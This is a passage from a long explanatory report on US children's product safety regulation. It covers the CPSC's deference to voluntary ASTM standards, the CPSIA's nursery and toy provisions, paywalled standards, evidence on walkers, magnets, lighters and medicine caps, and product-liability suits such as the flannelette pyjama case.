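Business groups think the CPSC should defer more to voluntary standards. In the blinds case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the law requires deference and that voluntary standards are effective, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce files amicus brief challenging Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023). WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* credits its standard with a significant fall in incidents and says members have "always considered compliance with the standard to be mandatory".

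Industry committees can be faster than regulators. WCMA presented its last revision in January 2022 and approved it that August. The CPSC published its first notice about corded blinds in January 2015 and took almost eight years to issue a rule, which a court then struck down.

Committees also catch technical problems. In 1999 the CPSC wanted to check bunk beds for neck entrapment with a probe cut at a 75-degree angle. ASTM members asked why, since playground equipment used a 55-degree probe that seemed to work. Agency staff searched their records and found no neck entrapments in playground structures that met the voluntary standard. The agency still kept the 75-degree probe in the final rule.

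A badly designed federal rule can be expensive because every manufacturer has to follow it. One maker of window blinds said that removing the cords would add $105 to each unit of one product and reduce its maximum size. Such fears may be exaggerated. According to the CPSC, sales of stock blinds rose after the 2018 change even though some prices doubled.

The main argument against deferring to voluntary standards is that children keep dying while regulators wait. The blinds industry took 22 years to get from its first standard to one that removed hazardous cords from stock products, although the CPSC says the industry had long known how to do it. Consumer Federation of America points to a two-year-old who died on a window covering in July 2023, while a court challenge was holding up the rule on custom blinds. That rule might not have saved the child, since it covered only blinds made after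 May 2023 and people keep old blinds for years.

The harm from delay is easy to miss because products stay in use for years. By the CPSC's figures, each year of delay added 50,000 noncomplying bunk beds, which would kill between two and four children over 15 years of use.

The argument that voluntary standards are faster is also partly circular. The CPSC is slow in part because the 1981 test requires so many findings, each of which opponents can challenge. Canada, where that test does not apply, had a rule against hazardous cords on all blinds, stock and custom, in force by 2022.

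Voluntary standards also tend to improve when a mandatory rule is close. WCMA presented its revision in the same month that the CPSC proposed its rule. In 1999, the ASTM bunk bed subcommittee voted for several of the changes in the agency's proposal while that proposal was pending. The timing is consistent with the threat of a mandatory rule causing these changes, but doesn't prove it. If the threat did cause them, deferring to voluntary standards works best when the regulator could plausibly step in.

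### The CPSC in 2026

The CPSC is less able to make that threat in 2026. The act gives it five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, and lets the president remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. WCMA argued in the blinds case that this limit on removal was unconstitutional, and the court struck down the rule without deciding that question.

An appeals court has since upheld the firing of Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka, ruling that the constitution allowed it. The judge who closed their case also cited a Supreme Court ruling from June that lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, Bicycle Retailer and Industry News reported. The president can now fire a commissioner for voting for a rule the president dislikes.

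With the two new commissioners, Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze, the agency has three of its five seats filled and can again issue rules.

The CPSC will have fewer people to write rules. The budget request for 2027 is for $135 million and 459 employees, cuts of 10% and 14% from 2025, according to Consumer Federation of America (2026). The request also recommends moving the agency's functions into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would end its existence as a separate agency. In January the CPSC's inspector general warned of "unprecedented turnover" among staff, Product Safety Letter (2026) reported. In October he recognised progress in how the agency is managed, according to a CPSC press release. Both findings can be true, but the blinds case shows how much a rule depends on having enough skilled staff to check the prices and the arithmetic.

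The CPSC's present leadership also prefers voluntary standards. It has withdrawn proposed rules on table saws, off-highway vehicles and aerosol dusters, among others. The CPSC defended the off-highway vehicle decision by citing "effective industry standards" and calling the hazard exceedingly rare. Product Safety Letter's *Trumka Faults CPSC for Taking Non-Independent Stance* (2026) reports that a rule on portable generators is still active. It also reports that carbon monoxide sensors, the subject of a proposed rule on furnaces and boilers, are now listed under voluntary standards work. Trumka told CBS News that more than a dozen other proposed rules had stalled since his removal. He has a stake in the matter, but Consumer Reports' *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026) also describes important rules as stalled or withdrawn.

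The 1981 test restricts when the CPSC can replace a voluntary standard with a mandatory one. A petitioner can demand an answer with reasons, but the test does not oblige the agency to replace a voluntary standard, even one that is plainly inadequate.

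## How Congress turned private standards into law

Congress can bypass the 1981 test by passing a statute, as it did for toys and nursery products in 2008 with the CPSIA. Later acts used a similar method for dressers and button batteries.

### Danny Keysar and the recalls of 2007

In 1998 a portable crib collapsed at a licensed childcare facility and strangled Danny Keysar, who was 16 months old. The crib had already been recalled. His parents founded Kids In Danger, and in 2001 Representative Janice Schakowsky introduced a bill on nursery products. The bill, which became known as Danny's Law, took seven years to pass.

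The recalls of 2007 revived Danny's Law. Enright reports that the CPSC recalled 276 children's products and toys that year, 80% more than the year before. Lead accounted for 109 of the recalls, and others involved small magnets or badly built cribs. Rachel Weintraub of the Consumer Federation of America told Enright that this was "an unfortunate opportunity", because Congress was finally paying attention and advocates had proposals ready. Congress could include Danny's Law in the larger bill, even though many of the recalls had nothing to do with cribs.

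Congress also worried about the regulator. The CPSC's staff and resources had shrunk considerably since the 1970s, and many observers doubted it could do its job, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*. The House passed the bill by 424 votes to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3. President Bush signed it on 14 August 2008, and Danny's Law became section 104.

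### Section 106: the toy standard

Section 106 took the edition of F963 that existed on the day of signing and made it binding 180 days later. It left out the flammability provisions and anything that repeated existing federal rules. The CPSC did not have to find that the standard was adequate or that its benefits justified its costs, because Congress had made the decision itself.

In the U.S. Code's *Mandatory toy safety standards*, Congress also required the CPSC to review the toy industry's standard, F963. The agency had a year to assess how well F963 dealt with magnets, toxic substances, cords, battery-operated toys and two shapes that can block a child's throat. It then had another year to issue rules, which had to be stricter than F963 wherever that would further reduce the risk of injury.

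A federal product standard normally overrides any state requirement on the same risk, unless the two are identical. Section 106 made an exception for states that already had toy safety laws, provided they filed those laws with the CPSC within 90 days. A state can also ask for permission to adopt a new rule, which must offer significantly more protection without unduly burdening interstate commerce.

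### Section 104: nursery products

Section 104 deals with nursery products one category at a time because no single standard covered them all. The U.S. Code's *Standards and consumer registration of durable nursery products* lists 12 categories, including cribs, high chairs, strollers, walkers and bassinets. For each category, the CPSC must assess the voluntary standard with consumer groups, manufacturers and independent experts. It must then issue a binding standard that is "substantially the same" as the voluntary one, or a stricter one if that would further reduce the risk of injury. Congress ordered the CPSC to cover at least two categories every six months.

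Under the 1981 test, an adequate voluntary standard that manufacturers follow prevents the CPSC from issuing a rule. Section 104 instead makes the voluntary standard the minimum for the rule. A committee can still write a weak standard, but the agency can add to it without proving that its additions are the least burdensome option.

Two other parts of section 104 respond directly to the way Danny died:

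- **Cribs already in use.** The act bars shops, childcare facilities and hotels, as well as manufacturers, from selling or providing a crib that does not meet the federal standard, even a used one. Congress relaxed this in 2011. Later revisions of the crib standard apply only to manufacturers and importers unless the CPSC extends them to others, who then get at least 12 months to comply.
- **Registration.** Manufacturers must supply a postage-paid card with each nursery product so that they can contact the owner about a recall. They must keep the owner's details for at least six years and may not use them for marketing.

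Section 104 is much easier for the CPSC to use than the ordinary procedure, so companies have a reason to dispute what it covers. It applies to "durable" products for children under five and lists 12 types, but the list is not exhaustive. The CPSC has regulated crib mattresses under section 104 even though they are not on the list.

One such dispute concerns padded loungers for babies. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks D.C. Circuit Court to Erase CPSC's Illegal Infant Support Cushion* (2025) describes a challenge by Heroes Technology, which had to stop making its Snuggle Me lounger because of a section 104 rule on infant cushions. The company argues that a cushion is a textile item, not a durable product, so the CPSC should have used the more demanding procedure. The company's lawyers say the rule covers about 2,000 other products.

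### Testing, certificates and tracking labels

Before 2008, a manufacturer could often say that a toy met F963 without showing anyone a test report. Under the CPSIA, an outside laboratory accepted by the CPSC must test samples of each children's product before the manufacturer or importer can certify it. The law also requires a permanent tracking label showing who made the product and when.

These requirements support one another. If a crib breaks, the label identifies the batch, the certificate identifies the company responsible, and the test report shows what the laboratory checked. But the tests cover only the hazards in the standard. Independent testing would not have made the old drop-side cribs safe, since most met the standard of the time.

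The act also strengthened enforcement. A company that had sold a dangerous product could previously choose whether to repair it, replace it or refund the price, but the CPSC now makes that choice. Customs officials must have illegal imports destroyed unless they allow the owner to export them. State attorneys general can also sue to enforce the rules.

Congress set the lead limits itself instead of relying on a private standard. The act allowed 600 parts per million in any part of a children's product from early 2009, 300 from August 2009, and 100 from August 2011 unless the CPSC found that limit technically infeasible. It also cut the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90.

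### What small manufacturers objected to

Independent testing costs small manufacturers more per item because a laboratory charges for each design, however many copies the company sells. If the tests for one toy cost $1,000, they add one cent to each toy for a company that makes 100,000 of them, but $20 for a woodworker who makes 50. Makers of handmade toys and clothes complained that they could not afford the tests.

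The first two lead limits applied to goods already on the shelves as well as to new ones. Charity shops had no practical way to test donated clothes and toys, and sellers of children's bicycles and motorbikes had stock with lead in the metal parts. The CPSC suspended enforcement for bicycles in June 2009.

Congress amended the act in August 2011, almost exactly three years after passing it. The U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* (2008), in its amended form, makes several concessions on lead:

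- The limits no longer apply to used children's products, except metal jewellery and items that the seller knows to be over the limit.
- They do not apply to off-highway vehicles at all, and metal bicycle parts may contain up to 300 parts per million.
- The limit of 100 parts per million applies only to goods made after it took effect.
- The CPSC must grant an exception if a product needs the lead, a child is unlikely to put it in their mouth and the exception would not measurably raise any child's blood lead level. The company has to prove all of this.

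Congress also eased testing requirements for the smallest manufacturers. A company with yearly sales of up to $1 million, adjusted for inflation, can register as a small-batch manufacturer. It can then skip some outside tests for a product if it makes no more than 7,500 units of it a year. It must still meet every standard, and it cannot skip outside tests for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint, small parts and faulty cribs.

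This seems a reasonable compromise, but the relief may go to some of the companies that most need checking. Small newcomers were among the firms that kept failing to meet the bunk bed standard in the 1990s.

### How a revised standard becomes law by default

Private standards change often, and a federal rule that names one edition would soon be out of date. Congress therefore made acceptance of each new edition the default:

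1. When ASTM revises a standard that the CPSC has adopted, it notifies the agency.
2. The CPSC has 90 days to reject the revision, which it can do only by finding that the revision does not improve safety.
3. If the CPSC does not reject it, the new edition becomes binding 180 days after the notice. For nursery products, the agency can set a later date.

The toy standard has had this procedure since 2008. Congress added it for nursery products in the 2011 amendments.

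Crib mattresses are one example of this process. In May 2018, CPSC staff asked an ASTM subcommittee to change the mattress standard, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Crib Mattresses* (2022). That rule adopted ASTM's 2021 edition but added several requirements, including a firmness test to prevent suffocation and a test for springs that break through the cover.

Another addition limited gaps in which a baby could become trapped. A cotton sheet that has shrunk in the wash can squeeze a mattress and open a gap at the corner of the crib. In the CPSC's test, a laboratory washes a fitted sheet in hot water and dries it at least twice, then puts it on the mattress. The corner gap may then be no more than 3.15 inches.

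ASTM later put much of this into its own standard, and the automatic procedure began. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Crib Mattresses* (2026) gives the dates:

- **1 October 2025.** ASTM approved the new edition.
- **4 November 2025.** ASTM notified the CPSC, which started the clock.
- **3 December 2025.** The CPSC asked the public how the changes would affect safety. It received four comments, two of them duplicates that were off the subject.
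- **2 February 2026.** The 90 days for rejecting the revision ended.
- **12 February 2026.** The CPSC published a rule that replaced the old edition with the new one.
- **3 May 2026.** This was the date for the new edition to take effect, 180 days after the notice.

The new edition includes the agency's firmness and spring tests, with some improvements. For example, laboratories must now wait at least 24 hours, instead of eight, for a mattress to inflate or regain its shape, because a partly flat mattress may pass a test it would otherwise fail. The CPSC dropped its own versions of these tests but kept the corner-gap test and a few other requirements that ASTM had not adopted.

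The default saves the agency much work but gives a private committee unusual power. A federal agency normally has to consider public comments before it changes a rule. The CPSC argued that it could skip this step for the mattress update because comments "would not lead to substantive changes to the standard". Anyone who wants different wording has to persuade the ASTM committee, where manufacturers are better represented than parents. In this case the CPSC limited the committee's power by keeping its own stricter requirements, so the revision could not remove them.

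The CPSC also kept updating its standards while it lacked a quorum. In the spring of 2026 it published updates for cribs, in *Safety Standard for Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2026), and for safety gates. New commissioners restored its quorum in September.

### Later acts on batteries, dressers and infant sleep

In 2008 Congress made an existing toy standard mandatory and asked the CPSC to look for weaknesses afterwards. In two 2022 acts, it set out what a private standard had to achieve before that standard could become mandatory.

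The first concerned button batteries, which can badly injure a child who swallows one. *Reese's Law* (2022) required warning labels and battery compartments that children aged six or younger could not easily open. It gave the CPSC a year to write a rule, but if a voluntary standard met the same requirements and took effect within 180 days, the agency could make that standard binding instead. CPSC's *Button Cell and Coin Battery* explains that the agency adopted UL 4200A-2023, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories. Later editions can become binding through the same 90-day and 180-day procedure.

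The second was the STURDY Act, which covers dressers that tip over. The CPSC had published its own dresser rule in November 2022, but Congress passed the act a month later and gave ASTM a chance to replace that rule. ASTM had 60 days to publish a standard with realistic tests for children weighing up to 60 pounds. It approved one in 34 days, though CPSC staff, manufacturers and consumer groups had been working on the problem for more than five years.

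CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) describes the three tests in the new standard. A dresser must stay upright in each of them:

- The tester opens all the doors and drawers. If at least half the storage space is then pulled out, the tester also fills the drawers with weights that stand in for clothes.
- The tester pulls the dresser forward with a force of 10 pounds, to imitate a child tugging on it.
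- The tester tilts the dresser with a block 0.43 inches thick, to imitate carpet, and puts 60 pounds on the edge of an open drawer.

The second test looks lenient. In a study that CPSC staff cited, children aged two to five could pull with about 6 to 26 pounds of force, so some can pull more than twice as hard as the test does.

Even so, Parents Against Tip-overs joined the furniture industry in asking the CPSC to accept the ASTM standard. The group wrote that the problem had "gone unresolved for far too long". A rule with the industry's support was also less likely to spend years in court. Kids In Danger and Consumer Reports supported the standard too. The commissioners voted three to one to accept the standard, and the agency's own rule never took effect. Richard Trumka, then a commissioner, called the decision a "grave error".

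In the Safe Sleep for Babies Act of 2022, Congress set its own rules instead of adopting a private standard, banning padded crib bumpers and sleepers with an incline of more than 10 degrees. The committee's standard for inclined sleepers had permitted dangerous inclines above that limit.

### Who may read the law?

When a rule incorporates a private standard by reference, the publisher keeps the copyright even though the text is now binding. A parent can read the crib mattress standard on ASTM's website but cannot copy or print it there. Otherwise, the parent has to buy it or make an appointment to see it at the CPSC's office near Washington.

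Lisa Milice challenged this arrangement while she was expecting a baby. She wanted to see the federal standard for infant bath seats, and CPSC staff told her to buy it from ASTM, which charged $56. She argued that the government may not keep binding law behind a paywall. The CPSC replied that the text was available in three ways, including free on ASTM's website. It also said it could not print the standard because it had no right to ignore ASTM's copyright.

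In *Milice v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2021), one D.C. Circuit judge suggested at the hearing that the agency open its reading room over Zoom, Courthouse News reported, but the court never decided the main question. It dismissed the case because Milice had filed it 153 days after the CPSC published the rule, and the limit was 60. A legal group had raised the same objection with the CPSC within the comment period, but by the time the agency answered, the deadline to sue had passed. Anyone challenging one of these updates therefore has to sue within 60 days, even if the agency hasn't replied.

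Opponents of the paywall have had more success under copyright law. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit, posted hundreds of standards that governments had made binding, and ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it in 2013. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* that posting such standards for non-commercial purposes was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission.

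In April 2026 another appeals court extended similar reasoning to a business. UpCodes, which runs a website of building codes, had posted ten ASTM standards on construction materials. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) explains, the court held that this was probably fair use, because UpCodes was making the law accessible and could not do that without copying the whole text. The ruling is preliminary, however. It only denied ASTM an immediate order to take the standards down, and the judges wanted more evidence about lost sales.

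ASTM's best argument is financial. It pays for its standards work by selling and licensing the texts, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. If sales collapsed, ASTM would have to charge its members more, which could make it even harder for consumer groups to join its committees. But nobody has shown the court how much of the revenue comes from standards that are part of the law. ASTM already lets people read many of those standards for free, so some free access is evidently compatible with its business.

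Children's products may be a harder case than building materials. The court thought the harm to ASTM's sales was probably limited, partly because UpCodes posted old editions, nine of which ASTM had since replaced. Under the CPSIA, automatic updating keeps the legally binding edition close to the newest one. A free copy of the crib mattress standard would therefore compete directly with the edition ASTM sells.

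Public.Resource.Org has since sued the CPSC itself under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain copies of the ASTM standards in the agency's rules. According to the group's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (Stoltz, Sobel, McSherry and colleagues, 2026), the agency refused its request on the grounds that the texts were copyrighted, commercial and confidential. The claim of confidentiality is odd, because companies must obey these standards and anyone can read them on ASTM's website.

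Congress may settle the matter with the Pro Codes Act, which four senators reintroduced in March 2026. The bill would let standards bodies keep their copyright when a standard becomes law, as long as they put the text online, free to read. Band (2026) opposed the bill for the libraries at a House hearing in April, in *Testimony of Jonathan Band on Behalf of the Library Copyright Alliance*. At the same hearing the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which publishes standards, objected that the bill would force nonprofit bodies to give their work away (ASME, 2026). Kupferschmid, who spoke for copyright owners, argued that court rulings had left the law unclear and that only Congress could fix it. IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026) notes that earlier versions of the bill failed in several Congresses.

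## What happened to injuries when standards changed

Injuries have often fallen after a safety standard became stricter, but some of the decline would have happened anyway. Accidental deaths among American children under five dropped from 44 per 100,000 in 1960 to 18.6 in 1990, according to Sherry Glied, a public health researcher, so almost any standard from that period can look successful in a before-and-after comparison. Injuries may also fall because sales of the product drop for unrelated reasons, or because a regulator recalls the worst models at the same time as it changes the rule.

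Researchers have tried to separate these causes for infant walkers, high-powered magnets, cigarette lighters and medicine packaging. Many of their studies use the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), a CPSC database of records from about 100 hospital emergency departments, which the agency uses to estimate national injury totals.

### Infant walkers

An infant walker is a seat in a wheeled frame that lets a baby who cannot yet walk move at up to four feet per second. Most walker injuries came from falls down stairs. CPSC staff began working on the problem with ASTM in 1994, according to CPSC's *Baby Walkers* (2008). The 1997 revision of the voluntary standard, F977, required walkers either to be wider than a standard doorway or to stop when a wheel dropped over the edge of a step. In 2010 the CPSC issued a mandatory standard with stricter design requirements, a uniform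 stair test and a new parking brake test, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Injuries Associated with Infant Walkers Still Sending Children to the Emergency Department* (2018).

*Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues, 2018) examines both changes using NEISS records from 1990 to 2014. It estimates that emergency departments treated about 231,000 children under 15 months for walker injuries in those 25 years. Between 1990 and 2003, while the stair requirements were still voluntary, yearly injuries fell by 84.5%, from 20,650 to 3,201, and stair falls dropped by 91%.

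The voluntary standard was only one of the reasons injuries fell. *Success in the prevention of infant walker-related injuries* (2006) reports that injuries stayed at about 23,000 a year from 1990 to 1994. In 1994 shops began to sell stationary activity centres, which keep a baby upright and busy without wheels, and many parents may have bought those instead. CPSC figures show that injuries had already fallen from 27,000 in 1992 to 14,300 in 1997, before many families could have owned one of the new walkers. Even in 1999, more than half of the 18 million walkers in use had no stair protection, Salon (1999) reported. Campaigners had also petitioned the CPSC in 1992 to ban walkers, which made parents more aware of the danger. Sims and her colleagues credit the publicity and the activity centres as well as the voluntary standard, The Hospitalist reports.

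Still, the new design probably mattered, because stair falls declined more than other walker injuries. Stair falls declined by 91%. If they made up 80% of the total in 1990, the study's percentages imply that all other walker injuries declined by a little under 60%. A drop in the number of walkers in use should reduce both by about the same proportion, so it would not explain the difference. Worried parents may also have closed stair gates more often, which could explain part of it.

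The drop in injuries after the mandatory rule was much smaller. Injuries averaged 2,801 a year in the four years before the rule and 2,165 in the four years after, a drop of 22.7%. Sims and colleagues had no comparison group, and they note that walker use was declining and families were throwing out older walkers, so the rule may have caused only part of the drop.

But part of the remaining problem was that some companies ignored the voluntary standard, and the CPSC could enforce the mandatory rule against them. The rule also made it easier to stop unsafe walkers at the border, and all ten walkers recalled between 2001 and 2010 were imports. Both walker deaths that the CPSC knew of from 2001 to 2003 involved walkers that did not meet the voluntary stair requirements.

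### High-powered magnets

Small, powerful magnets are sold in sets, often as desk toys for adults. If a child swallows two or more, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and tear holes in it. The sets disappeared from most shops in 2012, and the CPSC issued a mandatory standard for them in 2014. An appeals court struck down the standard in 2016, faulting the cost and benefit findings that the 1981 test requires. Magnet sets then returned with warning labels but no limits on size or strength, according to *Outcome of Zen Magnets v Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a post on the paediatric gastroenterology blog gutsandgrowth.

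CPSC's commissioners voted 5-0 for a new magnet rule in 2022. According to its *Magnets Business Guidance*, any loose magnet that fits inside the small-parts cylinder must now have a flux index, a measure of magnetic strength, below 50 kG² mm². The rule covers products made after 21 October 2022. Children's toys already had magnet limits under the toy standard.

Middelberg, Funk and colleagues (2021), in *Magnet Injuries in Children*, counted magnet cases involving people under 19 in the records of American poison centres:

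| Period | High-powered magnet sets | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2011 | On sale | 418 |
| 2012–2017 | Largely off the market | 281 |
| 2018–2019 | On sale again | 1,249 |

Cases fell by a third and then rose to more than four times the lower figure. (The paper calls this a 444% increase, but 1,249 is 444% of 281, so the increase was 344%.)

Calls to poison centres are an imperfect measure of harm. Only 3.9% of the cases had a confirmed medical effect, and news stories about magnets may have prompted more parents to call. But cases that needed hospital treatment also rose steeply, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Calls to Poison Centers about High-Powered Magnets Increased by 444% after Ban Lifted* (2021).

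Emergency department data show a similar pattern. HealthDay (2020) reported that Michael Flaherty and colleagues compared NEISS records from 2009 to 2012, 2013 to 2016 and 2017 to 2019, and found that visits fell when federal rules tightened and rose when they loosened. *Magnet Ingestions in Children Presenting to Emergency Departments in the United States* (Reeves, Rudolph and Nylund, 2020) reports a fivefold rise after 2017 in cases where a child who had swallowed several magnets needed more intensive care. Its estimate of 1,094 such cases is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 505 to 1,686.

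This is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because a long-term trend in child safety would be unlikely to reverse just as the magnets returned. But something else must have contributed to the rise, because there were three times as many cases in 2018 and 2019 as before the sets left the market. More companies may have been selling the sets, or the sets may have become more popular.

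The earlier fall is harder to attribute to the 2014 rule because it began two years before the rule. It shows the effect of taking the magnets off the market, which the CPSC had begun through enforcement against individual sellers. The later rise is better evidence about the rule because sellers could return once the rule was removed. The rise also suggests that warning labels were a poor substitute for limits on the magnets themselves. The CPSC reached the same conclusion in 2022, when it described safety messaging as historically ineffective. These studies all end in 2019, so they cannot show whether the new rule has worked.

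### Cigarette lighters

In the late 1980s, children under five playing with cigarette lighters started about 5,900 house fires a year, which killed 170 people. Since July 1994, a federal standard has required disposable lighters to be child-resistant. The manufacturer tests fuel-free lighters on a panel of children aged 42 to 51 months, and at least 85% of them must be unable to work the lighter in the time allowed.

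Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard for child resistant cigarette lighters*, evaluated the rule with a comparison group. They used reports from fire departments on fires that children had started with cigarette lighters, and compared children under five, whom the standard was meant to protect, with older children:

| Age of child | Fires in 1985–87 sample | Fires in 1997–99 sample | Ratio |
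|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 80 | 144 | 1.80 |
| 5 and over | 33 | 154 | 4.67 |

The later sample was larger, so the rise in the raw counts means little. But the count of fires started by younger children rose by a factor of 1.80, compared with 4.67 for older children. The ratio of these factors is 0.39, or 0.42 after adjusting for changes in the child population. Children under five therefore started 58% fewer fires than they would have if their fires had followed the same trend as older children's (confidence interval 38% to 77%).

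Applied to national figures for 1998, the estimate implies the standard prevented about 3,300 fires and 100 deaths that year. Smoke alarms, better buildings and a decline in smoking also reduced fires, but there is no obvious reason they would have helped younger children much more than older ones. The fire departments were not a random sample, though, and all three researchers worked for the CPSC, which had written the rule.

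The estimate may be too low, because a stiff lighter can also be too hard for a six-year-old to light. *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations* (Viscusi and Dalafave, 2022) avoided this problem by using adults as the comparison group. From NEISS data for 1990 to 2019, it estimated that the rule cut lighter injuries among children under five by 71%, and those serious enough for hospital admission by 85%. Injuries among those aged 5 to 17 also fell, by 38%.

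The method assumes that injury rates for children and adults would have followed the same trend without the rule. Only four years of earlier data were available to check this, and in those years the rate for young children more than tripled while the adult rate rose by 38%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so little data, the test could have missed a real difference. Even so, two studies with different data and comparison groups both found a large effect.

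Lighters also suit this kind of study because a disposable lighter lasts only two or three months, so almost every lighter in use should have met the standard by 1997. But when investigators collected 59 child-resistant lighters that young children had used to start fires, they found that someone had disabled the safety mechanism on 13 of them.

### Medicine packaging and less careful parents

Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970, and aspirin was one of the first medicines that had to have a child-resistant cap. Under the law, the cap must be significantly difficult, though not necessarily impossible, for children under five to open within a reasonable time, and it must not be difficult for most adults.

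Deaths of children under five from the medicines and household products that the rules cover fell 89%, from 216 in 1972 to an average of about 24 a year in 2016 to 2018, according to CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018*. But accidental deaths in general were also falling, and parents were giving children less aspirin. An earlier CPSC study adjusted for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in the use of each medicine, and still found that child-resistant packaging prevented up to 0.88 aspirin deaths and 1.27 prescription drug deaths a year for every million children under five.

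The economist W. Kip Viscusi disputed that the caps had helped. He found no significant effect on aspirin poisoning, and an alarming rise after 1972 in the rate at which children swallowed painkillers. He argued that parents overestimated the protection from "childproof" caps and became less careful about where they kept medicines. Some parents also found the caps so awkward that they left them off. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1985) extended the criticism to the CPSC's work as a whole and found no clear evidence that it had made products safer.

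The number of poisonings depends on how often children get hold of a bottle and how often they then manage to open it. If a cap halves their chance of opening a bottle, but they get hold of bottles twice as often because parents more often leave them within reach, the number of poisonings stays the same.

Viscusi's own work on lighters shows that a safety device can succeed even if parents do become less careful. Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, studied 200 people who tried child-resistant lighters at home. Parents became less concerned about safety, and 48% thought parents would be less careful about where they left such lighters. But only 5% of the children tested could work the new lighter, compared with 38% for an ordinary one. Children would have had to get hold of lighters more than seven times as often to cancel out the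 benefit. (The lighter manufacturer BIC commissioned the research.)

Later evidence on medicine deaths favours the caps. Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, used death rates from 1964 to 1992, covering a decade before the packaging and almost two decades after it. A recent review, *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, describes falls of nearly 45% in fatal medicine poisonings among young children. It also notes that more than half of child poisonings still involve packaging that meets the standard. The caps mainly slow a child down, so they may reduce deaths by a larger proportion than poisonings if an adult often arrives before the child has swallowed much. That could explain part of the disagreement with Viscusi, though not the rise he found in painkiller cases.

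### What the studies support

None of these studies isolates the effect of making a standard mandatory. Researchers would need a standard that became law with no change to its text, but the 2010 walker rule changed the tests as well as their legal status. The lighter and packaging rules introduced new safety features and required them at the same time, so those studies mostly measure whether the features worked.

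Small numbers of injuries make the problem worse. *Monitoring Injuries Associated with Mandated Children's Products in Australia* found only 202 walker injuries in emergency department records from Queensland between 1999 and 2014. With about 13 cases a year, a rule would need a very large effect to be distinguished from chance. Deaths are even rarer, and for many nursery products there will never be enough for a reliable statistical test.

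The walker figures are good evidence that a voluntary standard can work. The walker standard addressed the main cause of injury, CPSC staff helped write it, and manufacturers had reason to cooperate after campaigners asked for a ban. Not every voluntary standard meets these conditions. The one for inclined sleepers covered the wrong hazard.

Mandatory rules can also prevent many injuries, as the lighter studies show, but they may add only a modest benefit when most manufacturers already follow a good voluntary standard. Yearly walker injuries had already fallen by 84.5% by 2003, seven years before the mandatory rule, and the rule's main advantage was that it could be enforced against importers who had not followed the voluntary standard. The magnet studies show the risk of removing a rule when no effective voluntary standard replaces it. Sellers brought back a product that the rule had kept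 off the market, and within three years poison centres were handling more cases than ever.

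## What lawsuits did to product makers, and what they are doing to AI companies

An injured child's family can sue a manufacturer whether or not the safety standard for its product is mandatory. Elkind told the Senate in 1970 that such suits seldom made manufacturers act in advance, and the record since then partly supports him. But some suits have pushed companies to follow standards they had ignored. Families and state governments are now trying similar methods against chatbot companies.

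### How a lawsuit changes a product

Before a trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. This stage, called discovery, can reveal what a manufacturer knew about accidents and when. A family whose dresser tipped over can't find out on its own how many others did. The parents of a toddler killed in 2017 alleged that IKEA knew of at least 113 tip-overs, according to JURIST's *IKEA reaches settlement with family of child killed by furniture* (2020).

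Damages raise the cost of an unsafe design. Suppose a safer part adds $2 to the cost of making each unit of a product that sells a million units. A company that looks only at money will fit the part if it expects to pay injured families more than $2 million without it. The expected payout can be much smaller than the harm, because many families never sue and others can't prove what happened. Courts can also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company, in addition to compensation for the family.

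Most suits settle before a verdict. The company pays, usually without admitting fault, and may also agree to change its designs or warnings, which a jury could not have ordered. But a settlement sets no precedent and binds only the companies that sign it.

### Pyjamas that passed the federal test

In December 1969, four-year-old Lee Ann Gryc reached across an electric stove to turn off a timer, and her cotton flannelette pyjamas caught fire. She suffered severe burns over 20% of her body. Riegel Textile had made the fabric, which met the federal flammability standard. A jury nevertheless awarded her $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld both sums in *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp.* (1980).

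The federal test was a poor guide to how pyjamas burn. A laboratory held a small strip of dried fabric at 45 degrees and applied a flame for one second. Fabric with a raised surface, like flannelette, passed if it did not ignite in that second, or if it took more than four seconds to burn five inches. Riegel's flannelette passed comfortably. But when an expert re-created the accident with a mannequin, the pyjama top ignited at once and burned from hem to neck in four or five seconds. Pyjamas made of newsprint burned only slightly faster, and newspaper also passed the federal test, by a margin of 48%.

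The textile industry devised the test, and Congress adopted it in 1953 mainly to keep certain highly flammable synthetics off the market. Like the later standard for inclined sleepers, the test covered the wrong hazard.

Riegel's own documents hurt its case most. Its head of research knew that newspaper passed the flammability test. In 1956 a senior official wrote that the company was "always sitting on somewhat of a powder keg" with its flannelette. In an April 1968 letter, another official wrote that trials of flame-retardant flannelette had gone well, but that Riegel would not use the treatments until federal law required them because of their cost. Riegel's experts testified that the treatments would have ruined the fabric, but the jury could infer from the letter that the real obstacle was cost.

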